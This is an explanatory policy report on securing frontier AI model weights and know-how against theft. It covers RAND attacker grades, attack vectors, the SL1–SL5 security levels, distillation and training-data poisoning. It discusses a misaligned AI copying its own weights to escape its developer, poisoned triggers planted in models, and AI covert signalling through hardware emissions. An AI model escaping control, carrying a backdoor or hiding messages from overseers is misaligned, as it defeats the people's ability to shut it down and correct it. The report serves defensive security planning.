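In the escape scenario, a misaligned AI copies its own weights to computers outside the company, without help from an outside attacker. Misaligned means that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The developers can shut it down only while every copy runs on their own hardware. Limits on the data leaving that hardware would make it harder for the AI to escape and for a person to steal the weights. Aschenbrenner calls security "the first line of defense" against misaligned systems, and warns that people would regret failing to test a superintelligence on isolated machines.

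A misaligned AI system might not need to escape to do a great deal of damage, because staff and customers already give models access to email, code and money. It might also persuade someone to let it out. Containment could still help even if it holds only long enough for developers to notice that something is wrong and respond.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better at escaping. If so, security would work best on early systems, which are less able to kill everyone, and worst on the later systems that could.

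### Attacks on weak infrastructure

Poorly protected computers outside the AI companies could give a hostile person or an escaped AI system the means to do harm. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, doubts that AI changes this situation as much as people fear. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. For several years attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people, but these have not revolutionised their work. Defenders outnumber attackers, can use the same models, and can check software before releasing it.

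Saxe's point about skilled teams doesn't address what happens when unskilled people get the same abilities. Few expert teams exist, and many work for governments that have reasons for restraint. Cheap AI hacking systems could let people without such reasons carry out similar attacks.

An attack on infrastructure that caused a long blackout could kill a great many people, but it would be unlikely to cause extinction, since humans lived without electricity for most of their history. Weak infrastructure seems more likely to contribute to extinction indirectly. An escaped AI system would need computers to run on and perhaps money to pay for them, and it could get both by hacking. Someone planning to release a pathogen might break into a laboratory's systems. Better security would make these plans harder, although an attacker with millions of possible targets may need only a few weak ones.

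### Agreements to stop or slow down

Several proposals call for governments to delay the most dangerous AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a path in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying it, potentially for decades, until someone can build it safely. Such a pause could lower the risk because, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes, safety research can continue after research on new capabilities stops.

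During a pause in AI development, companies would still have the models they had already built. An outsider who stole the best of them could carry on from where everyone else had stopped. Governments that expected this would have a reason to cheat on a pause agreement or refuse to sign it. Some advocates conclude that no agreement can hold while anyone can steal the models.

A thief would still need chips, so that conclusion is too strong. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises the case for *AI 2040*'s plan. A secret project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. Theft would become a greater problem as the pause went on. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms alone cut the computing power needed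 for a given result about threefold each year. If secret research continued at anything like that pace, a stock of chips too small at the start could later be large enough. A long pause therefore depends on protecting algorithmic insights as well as weights.

Security also cannot bring about an agreement that governments do not want. *AI 2040* gives its proposal, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if that happens, one of the people behind the plan expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

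### An example with invented probabilities

Some people think the main danger is a developer's own misaligned system, in which case theft would hardly matter. The numerical example in the table shows how much the benefit of better security depends on whether they are right. The probabilities are all invented, and each is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

| Step | Weak security | Strong security |
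|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a sufficiently capable model | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The thief has enough chips to develop it further | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The thief loses control of it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The system then kills everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All four steps multiplied together | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Suppose better security cuts the risk of extinction through theft by four fifths, from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the developer's own system kills everyone without any theft, by acting through connections the developer gave it, and that better security leaves this risk unchanged. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk falls by about an eighth, from 5.95% (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) to 5.19% (1 − 0.998 × 0.95).

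Security looks far more valuable if we guess that the developer's own system carries a risk of only 0.5%. Better security would then cut the total risk from about 1.5% to 0.7%, a fall of more than half. So people who disagree about the value of security may agree about how likely theft is but disagree about how well developers can control what they build.

The two dangers may not be independent. If the argument about lost time is right, a theft makes the original developer hurry, which makes its own system more dangerous. Suppose the risk from that system is 4% without a theft and 6% after one. Cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 10% would then lower the average risk from 5% to 4.2%. This further reduction of 0.8 percentage points is as large as the one from the theft route itself. Security that also stopped the developer's system from escaping would reduce the risk even more.

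### Costly thefts and deadly ones

Many of the facts that people cite in favour of better security show only that a theft would cause economic or military harm. Stealing a leading model would save a rival the cost of developing one, and could give its army or industry a large advantage. These are good reasons for a company or a government to pay for protection, but they don't show that anyone would die. *Securing AI from exfiltration* also warns that a state could use a stolen model to set up a permanent totalitarian regime, which would be terrible but would not be extinction.

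Anthropic makes both kinds of argument. It says that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by acting against chip smuggling and distillation. It calls such a lead "enormously advantageous", which is mostly a point about national power. It adds that the lead would help efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts, which could be relevant to extinction risk.

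The case for a link to extinction is strongest for chains of events that include a loss of control, because an AI system with its own aims might keep pursuing survivors after a human attacker had stopped or died. These chains are also the hardest to test, because their later steps involve systems that nobody has built yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no public record from which to estimate the probability of even the first step.

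### Security before racing

American AI companies often justify pushing ahead by saying that the United States must stay ahead of China. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that these companies cannot keep out a determined state, and that if China stole a superhuman automated researcher, the American lead would vanish just when the companies needed it for safety work. He concludes that it makes no sense for America to let them push the frontier until they can stop such a theft.

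His premise that security is weak has some support. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that reviews cited by the Financial Times in December 2026 placed the two companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That is enough protection against criminals but not against states.

Before Harjas, *The Leopold Model*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, also put security before speed. It opposed pushing the frontier faster and listed poor security among the problems that would have to be fixed before its author could support doing so. Aschenbrenner shares most of Harjas's premises, but he wants companies to improve their security immediately and keep racing. He admits that a company that slowed down by 10% alone might lose to its competitors. But if every American company slowed down that much to improve security,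 he argues, the country would keep an edge, whereas it would have none if everything were stolen.

"No sense" overstates the case. Companies have other reasons to build better models, including profit and competition with each other, which the argument doesn't weaken. The argument also depends on theft being nearly certain and complete. If there were a 50% chance of a theft that would cut a twelve-month lead to one month, the expected lead would still be six and a half months.

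A narrower version of the argument does not require theft to be certain. If America slowed down, China would keep working and might catch up by itself, so stopping would not preserve a lead either. But when China steals an American company's advance, both countries reach dangerous systems sooner, and neither gains time for safety work. For someone who wants to race for the sake of safety, the likelier theft is, the more each advance reduces the time that racing was supposed to gain.

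## How could a frontier model be stolen or tampered with?

The chance of theft depends on who the attackers are and how many ways in they have. The standard list of attack routes is still the one in RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND researchers reprinted the report's five levels of attacker unchanged in July 2026, and the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times cited in December 2026 used the report's scale of protection.

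For the 2024 study, the researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and six were government security specialists. The others were security experts from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two insider-threat specialists. The researchers also searched academic papers, company reports, government documents and the press for proof that someone had used each method on a real system. A method without public proof could still be included if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several said it had been used in secret.

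The experts then scored the methods, commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a strict average, because some experts gave only ranges or remarks. RAND disregarded anyone who called an attack infeasible for a type of attacker known to have carried it out.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades each operation by the effort behind it, which it calls operational capacity (OC), so a state can run OC4 operations against many targets and save OC5 operations for a few.

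| Grade | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people in various professions, a year | $10 million |
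| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders and criminal syndicates in the same category, OC3, because defending against either takes a similar investment. The grouping is awkward, since a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems.

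An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. How much protection an AI company needs therefore depends heavily on whether a state would use one of its few OC5 operations on the company's models.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND found 38 attack vectors and sorted them into nine categories. The table gives one of RAND's cases for each category. None of these cases involved stealing a frontier model's weights, but several of the victims had invested heavily in security.

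| Category and number of vectors | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Attackers used four zero-days to spy on employees' iPhones at Kaspersky, a security company. |
| Misusing passwords and other credentials (4) | Lapsus$, a loose group that allegedly included teenagers, obtained sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, which issued certificates vouching for websites, created false ones that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. |
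| Bypassing the main defences (3) | In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords. |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | Someone put a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, which many AI developers use, and extracted data from infected computers. |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | The CIA used microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up signals from a cipher machine. |
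| Physical access (7) | Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes at a bank in London. |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Hackers who compromised the software supplier SolarWinds also affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon. |
| Human intelligence (5) | Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her opposition to American policy in Central America, spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade. |

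The Microsoft case is a reason not to rely on a model's size to protect it, since size only helps if someone is monitoring what leaves the network. RAND's researchers expected the large size of weight files to make theft easier to notice, but the data exposed in the Microsoft case was as large as 19 copies of a two-terabyte model.

Recruiting an employee may also be easier than it sounds. RAND points out that a spy can pretend to work for anyone and adapt the story to the employee's beliefs. For instance, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help with what looks like a plan to slow it down.

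Many of these methods are enough on their own to steal the weights, so strong protection against one does not make up for weakness against another. A company with excellent software security could still have its model stolen through a forgotten backup or a bribed engineer.

### What the feasibility scores mean

For each vector, RAND gives a score to each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

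| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery and other willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
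| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

OC5 operations score 5 on 20 of the 38 attack vectors. Amateurs score above 1 on only 10 and never above 3.

These scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic, widely available protection, so they are not the odds of stealing a model from OpenAI or Google. If an attack targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the score is for a company that has that defence. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to accept the cost and risk.

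An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. If a theft takes three steps, and each has a 70% chance of success once the one before has worked, the whole theft has a 34% chance of success. Repeated attempts raise the odds, so ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same company are not independent, though, since one good defence might stop them all.

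The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks and what weaker attackers could do, and they agreed that insiders were a serious risk. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence and the abilities of OC4 and OC5 attackers. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers who most worry people concerned about the theft of a frontier model.

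Experts disagreed especially about two attack vectors, side-channel attacks and access to zero-days (unknown flaws) at scale. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use, sounds or radio signals. Many experts thought these traces leak data too slowly for an attacker to steal a whole model, but an attacker might get a short key that unlocks the weights. Monitoring and several layers of defence may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but perhaps not one who has 50. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the company whose product is affected.

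The experts agreed mainly that there was a lot they did not know about attacks specific to AI. Their views on model extraction, which means working out a model's weights from its answers, ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers have recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access, but this does not show that a thief could recover a whole model.

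### Attacks that probably take a state

RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. By that definition its table of scores contains nine. Eight become feasible at OC4:

- hiding a deliberate weakness in a security product or standard
- extracting the weights from a model's answers
- side-channel attacks
- defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms
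- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- an armed break-in
- placing a trained agent among a company's recruits
- gaining financial or legal leverage over the company itself

The ninth, a military takeover of the site, becomes feasible only at OC5, where it scores 2. Any score above 1 counts as feasible, which is a low bar. Still, a company that prepares only for criminals could ignore all nine, and several fall outside the normal work of a computer security team.

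### Attacks that nobody detects

Counting publicly known attacks would underestimate what capable states can do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an attacker discovering a zero-day and an outsider discovering it.

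States may also know methods that aren't publicly known. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking codes, by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it, but it became public only in the late 1980s. Market prices can also overstate what an attack costs a state. RAND gives prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, but a state that already has a stock of them pays very little extra to attack one more company.

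Outsiders cannot check this argument, because the officials who say that secret attacks are common cannot publish their evidence. Those officials' experience also may not apply to AI companies. The long delays before attacks are discovered are good evidence that public records miss some, but they don't show how many.

### State espionage against technology firms

States are known to spy on technology companies. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US government commission, traces Chinese operations back more than twenty years. In 2009, hackers stole intellectual property from large American technology companies, including Google, in Operation Aurora. A 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping raised hopes that China would stop hacking for commercial gain, but Lohn hears less optimism now. He describes hacking as one method alongside buying data, recruiting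 experts and smuggling AI chips.

Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and computer security at Georgetown University, thinks China's motives for stealing AI are mixed. Chinese companies compete mainly by offering cheap, freely available models that are good enough for many uses, and China blocks American AI services. But leading models now give their users an advantage in hacking. When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic was not offering Claude Mythos to the public, so China would have had to steal it to test it. AI companies also had records of thousands of newly found flaws in other people's software, and those records would be worth stealing even without a model.

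Many of these companies are young and have little experience of sophisticated espionage, so attempts to spy on them are plausible. But Lohn's examples from the AI industry involve chips, recruitment and the copying of model outputs, and none is a confirmed theft of weights.

### Know-how in conversations and on screens

RAND's 2024 list covers only the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it, with the help of 20 experts, to the theft of know-how for building better models. It lists 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier list. Six are new, including coaxing information out of someone in conversation, looking over a researcher's shoulder, and learning from former employees.

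A company can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but some know-how is short enough to reveal in conversation. Workshop participants thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call, a chat at a party, or a visible screen.

The experts were most concerned about human intelligence gathering, including from employees who accidentally reveal too much. They judged some routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes work mainly because defenders make mistakes. An AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could also reveal restricted work to unauthorized employees.

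Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen training method is useless until the thief supplies chips, data and engineers, but it can then improve every later model, so it may be more valuable than weights to a thief who can wait. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that the value of such know-how may not last. Rivals sometimes discover the same idea themselves or infer it from how a product behaves, and secrecy protects the developer's advantage only until then.

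### Sabotage during training

RAND also left out the poisoning of training data, because it was less likely to be part of a theft. An attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with unwanted behaviour, and training adjusts the weights to connect the two. The model can behave normally in every test that lacks the trigger, and testers do not know what to look for.

The attacker may not need many examples. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger. That is a tiny share of a frontier model's training data, much of which developers collect from public sources. But making a model misbehave in one simple way is much easier than giving it a complicated hidden aim, so the result does not show that a saboteur could easily cause a disaster.

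An attacker might also tamper with the software that trains a model, the labels that people attach to its data, or the chips. Tampered software can spread widely before anyone notices. According to RAND, in 2018 someone added bitcoin-stealing code to a component of a popular software package. Nobody discovered it for nearly two months, and by then it had been downloaded 8 million times.

Testing for sabotage is also hard because faults can depend on who is using the model. The security company CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. This shows that a model could pass a general test and still fail particular users, though it does not prove that anyone planted the fault deliberately.

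Sabotage can also help attackers steal information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that attackers might poison a model so that it gathers a company's secrets and leaks them when triggered. Security staff at frontier companies told the researchers this was a growing concern.

### Copying through the front door

Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because the copier wants a large supply of the model's answers, and a developer that sells access to the model already provides them. Distillation may break the terms of use, but Lohn says it is unclear whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it.

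Accusations against Chinese companies go back several years. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's paid service. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged that campaigns based mainly in China were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

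The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cyber and infrastructure security agency, issued a more detailed warning in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the companies had done this in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

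According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding agent that it was a MiniMax product. The companies accessed the models through cloud providers, resellers that hide their customers' identities, and a grey market of "transfer stations" that get around bans on Chinese users. They saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a model developer blocked one.

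The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work on AI, but the numbers are not enough to show whether that is true. Developers usually train a large model on trillions of tokens, so billions of copied ones are probably more useful for refining particular skills than for building a model from nothing. Many of the abilities the agencies list, such as coding and tool use, are consistent with this. Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. This does not refute the overall accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

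Distillation also makes it harder to say what a model cost. DeepSeek said training V3 cost $5.6 million. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that it excludes earlier research, and that analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

In 2024, RAND gave distillation a score of only 2 for OC3 and OC4 attackers and 3 for OC5, but warned that this could change very rapidly. Either those scores were too low, or copying some of a model's skills is much easier than reproducing the whole model. Either way, a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose part of its lead. The agencies therefore want developers to look for suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which amounts to sabotaging the copiers' training data.

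### Cheaper attacks since 2024

AI tools have made some of these methods easier since RAND's experts scored them. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models to attack real organisations. The techniques were ordinary, but AI could try many of them, and layers of defence work less well against an attacker that keeps probing for gaps. AI can also shorten the time an attacker needs to study a published security fix and attack anyone who has not installed it.

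In April 2026 Lohn still considered the danger of a large increase in China's hacking ability "more hypothetical than realized". AI could make a bigger difference to weaker attackers. RAND's scores depend partly on an attacker's budget, and in 2024 the cheapest zero-day on the market would have used up an OC2 attacker's entire budget. If AI can find a comparable flaw for a few hundred dollars, RAND's scores for hobbyists and lone professionals are too low.

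## What would it take to keep out the most capable states?

In 2024, RAND researchers thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. They still described what an adequate defence might look like at SL5, the highest of their five security levels.

For each level, RAND gives a benchmark that lists the minimum measures experts thought a company would need, including all those from the levels below. The benchmarks are meant as a guide, and a company might get the same protection in other ways.

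| Level | Attacker it should stop | Independent layers of defence | Security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Not specified | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | Not specified | A qualified team on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | 2 | Two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies (OC4) | 4 | About 100 people |
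| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 8 | As at SL4, plus a team that hunts for zero-days |

RAND is more cautious about SL5, the top level, than about the others. It says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that someone could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5.

A layer of defence is independent if the security team believes it would hold even after all the others had failed. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, a quarter of attempts would get through two layers, but only about one in 250 would get through eight. Real layers are rarely that independent, since one bribed administrator might control several.

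### SL1 and SL2

At SL1, a company relies on well-known products. It encrypts the weights as best it can, records who opens them, requires a second proof of identity at login, and installs most software updates within two weeks. The weights are mostly stored with ordinary cloud providers, whose data centres have guards. RAND considers this reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

The main step up to SL2 is centralising the weights. The company keeps them on a limited number of monitored servers and never on laptops, and either blocks unauthorised copies or regularly searches its network for them. Many later controls depend on this, because a company cannot guard copies it doesn't know about. SL2 also requires staff to log in with physical security keys and an outside firm to try to break in. In May 2025, Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies still sometimes had weights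 on their laptops, which would fail SL2.

SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

### SL3

At SL3, even authorised researchers cannot simply read the weights. RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working:

- They use a program that the security team has checked, which takes in text or training signals and returns only the results.
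- They run any code they like on a server that lets very little data out.
- They work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

The first option is hard to get right, because even if a function returns only a single weight, a thief could steal the weights by calling it a trillion times. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work also need full access to the weights, so a company at SL3 would have to replace those tools or confine them to the isolated room.

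For the second option, RAND describes a server that returns 400 kilobytes an hour, at which rate copying out two terabytes would take about 570 years. RAND also suggests limiting total output to under 1% of the size of the weights per year, and giving each of perhaps 50 researchers an allowance of one gigabyte a month. For a two-terabyte model, these two limits are inconsistent, because 50 researchers using their full allowance would take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the size of the weights.

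RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the output-limited server, at most 50 work directly with the weights in isolation, and at most 20 make copies. Some of its experts insisted that the number of people with access had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

SL3 also requires an insider threat programme. The company checks every employee's background, screens people with access to the weights every six months, and teaches staff what to report. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting is therefore worthwhile, but a company relying on it alone would probably miss most thieves.

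### SL4 and confidential computing

At SL4, the company assumes that a state may be able to break into any piece of software, so it builds its most important protections into hardware. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines, which communicate with the outside only through simple, specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary code. The hardware also caps how much data can leave through all connections combined, for example at 5% of the size of the weights per year.

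Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours for review, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. The company also tests its security continuously with software that sits beside the weights and tries to copy itself out.

Confidential computing addresses a weakness of ordinary encryption. A company can encrypt weights in storage and on the move, but a chip must decrypt them to calculate with them, and at that point anyone who controls the computer might read them. In confidential computing, a protected area of the chip does the decrypting, and even the computer's own operating system cannot see inside. For model weights it would work as follows:

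1. The protected area creates an encryption key that never leaves it.
2. The chip proves to the owner of the weights that it is genuine and is running approved software.
3. The weights arrive encrypted.
4. The protected area decrypts them, runs only code that the company has checked and signed, and outputs only the model's answer.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though they disagreed about much else at the higher levels. In 2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. It also does nothing to stop distillation, because the model's answers still leave the chip.

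### SL5

These are the main measures that SL5 adds in RAND's own summary table, with some details from its longer description:

| Area | What SL5 adds |
|---|---|
| Storage | A completely isolated network for the weights, or sealed devices that can run a model but cannot output its weights |
| Hardware | Mathematical proof that key components work as designed, and added noise and delays to hide physical traces |
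| Buildings | Several armed guards, no one alone with the system, and frequent inspections for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables |
| Connections | External links only for critical production uses, with most communication parts physically removed or disabled |
| Keys | No way to recover a lost key |
| Official standard | Protection equal to what the American government requires for its most sensitive secrets |
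| AI model | An answering time that does not depend on the values of the weights |
| Suppliers | Software and hardware made by the company itself or by extremely reliable sources |
| People | Bodyguards and counter-intelligence help for senior officials and staff with sensitive access |
| Testing | A constant search for zero-days in the company's own systems |
| Priorities | No exceptions to the security rules, even while the system is down |

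RAND's template for the sealed devices is the hardware security module, a box that holds a secret key and uses it to sign data without revealing it. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most important keys in these modules. RAND would like a version that holds all of a model's weights, which would let a company serve customers without exposing the weights to its staff. It knew of no such device in 2024.

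RAND said SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to do so. RAND's experts disagreed about what would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The benchmark therefore rests on informed opinion, and nobody has tested it against a real OC5 attack.

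### The SL5 standard of 2026

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this benchmark into more specific requirements. The first draft has 43 requirements, called controls, such as approval by two people for a sensitive command. They are grouped into ten families, such as access and personnel. The controls come from a catalogue by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many high-security organisations already use it, so the draft covers only what SL5 would change.

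The draft goes beyond RAND's benchmark by covering sabotage and loss of service as well as theft, and algorithmic insights as well as weights. Its design has an outer network with no internet connection, where researchers work and run experiments. Inside that network are weight enclaves, which hold the most capable models and everything that needs direct access to their weights, including training.

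Each enclave must be in a single building. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may join them directly, and large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several sites, since the chips involved normally exchange data constantly. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests that the sites could exchange updates by courier once a day for some kinds of training.

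An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot experiment by typing commands there. When a model writes code for its own experiments, the code runs on confined machines in the outer network, so that an untested program never has direct access to the weights.

Capped outbound bandwidth means that hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is a last line of defence because it slows a theft even if nobody notices it. The draft does not give a number, but says the limit should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

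The outer network can link several sites, and each link passes through two encryption devices in a row. Different companies make the two devices, so an attacker who knows a secret flaw in one still has to get through the other.

*Shielded rooms.* All equipment on the network is in windowless, soundproofed rooms built to American intelligence agencies' rules for handling secrets. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, and nobody may use wireless devices inside. Computers that process the protected models also sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The racks are shielded partly because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

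*Staff vetting.* The company assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a private version of the form that American officials complete for a security clearance. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the shielded rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. The company rechecks them every 13 months and restricts what work they can do after leaving.

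The draft identifies vetting and the screening of outside data as being among its weakest points. A private company cannot consult government intelligence files when vetting staff, and state laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor them. The company must also screen all incoming data for hidden attacks, such as poisoned training examples, but the best available methods do not stop sophisticated attackers, and nobody yet knows how to do so.

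### Building first, switching on later

The draft deliberately omits most SL5 requirements and focuses on what takes years to prepare: buildings, chips and trained people. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it cannot easily shield a finished data centre. It also has to request security features before a chip maker finalises a design, because nobody can add them afterwards.

The target is 2028 or 2029 because the task force expects such protection to matter most then. The standard is mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. Companies that want suitable buildings and chips by then would have to start years ahead.

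The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, because working under SL5 rules all the time would slow them down while their rivals kept going. A company could make the slow preparations now and put off the daily inconvenience until the danger justified it. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the task force is already prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies.

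A state could copy a model during the delay, and the new protections would not get it back. Six months is also a long time in AI development, so a company would have to decide to switch before it trained the model it most wanted to protect. Nobody has yet shown that an operating AI company could make the switch in six months.

### How long a theft would take

A bandwidth cap works only if the weights are much larger than anything the company needs to send out. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, an attacker controls a machine that can read them, and the speed of the outgoing connection is the only obstacle. The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by that speed. The last column assumes that the attacker first rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks the model to half a terabyte. RAND advises companies to plan for this, because models still work fairly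 well after rounding.

| Outgoing rate | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Rounded copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 4 megabytes a second | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 limit) | 40 months | 10 months |
| 100 gigabytes a year (RAND's SL4 example, 5%) | 20 years | 5 years |

The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including hard drives and paper. For a two-terabyte model, this fixed limit is looser than it first appears. RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, and a quarter of the rounded copy is 125 gigabytes, which could leave in two and a half months. A company at SL5 would still have to apply the stricter SL4 limit to its network connections, so the 50-gigabyte limit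 matters mainly for data that people carry out.

A large public service could not operate under either limit. A service that sent customers a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send four megabytes a second, or about 10 terabytes a month, roughly 200 times RAND's SL5 limit. An attacker who replaced all the answers with model weights could steal the whole model in about six days.

Customers would quickly complain if every answer turned into nonsense, so a careful thief would use only a small part of the connection. Using 1% of it, the thief would need about 19 months for a full copy and nearly five months for a rounded one. A cap high enough for a big public service would not by itself prevent theft, and the company would have to detect the misuse in time.

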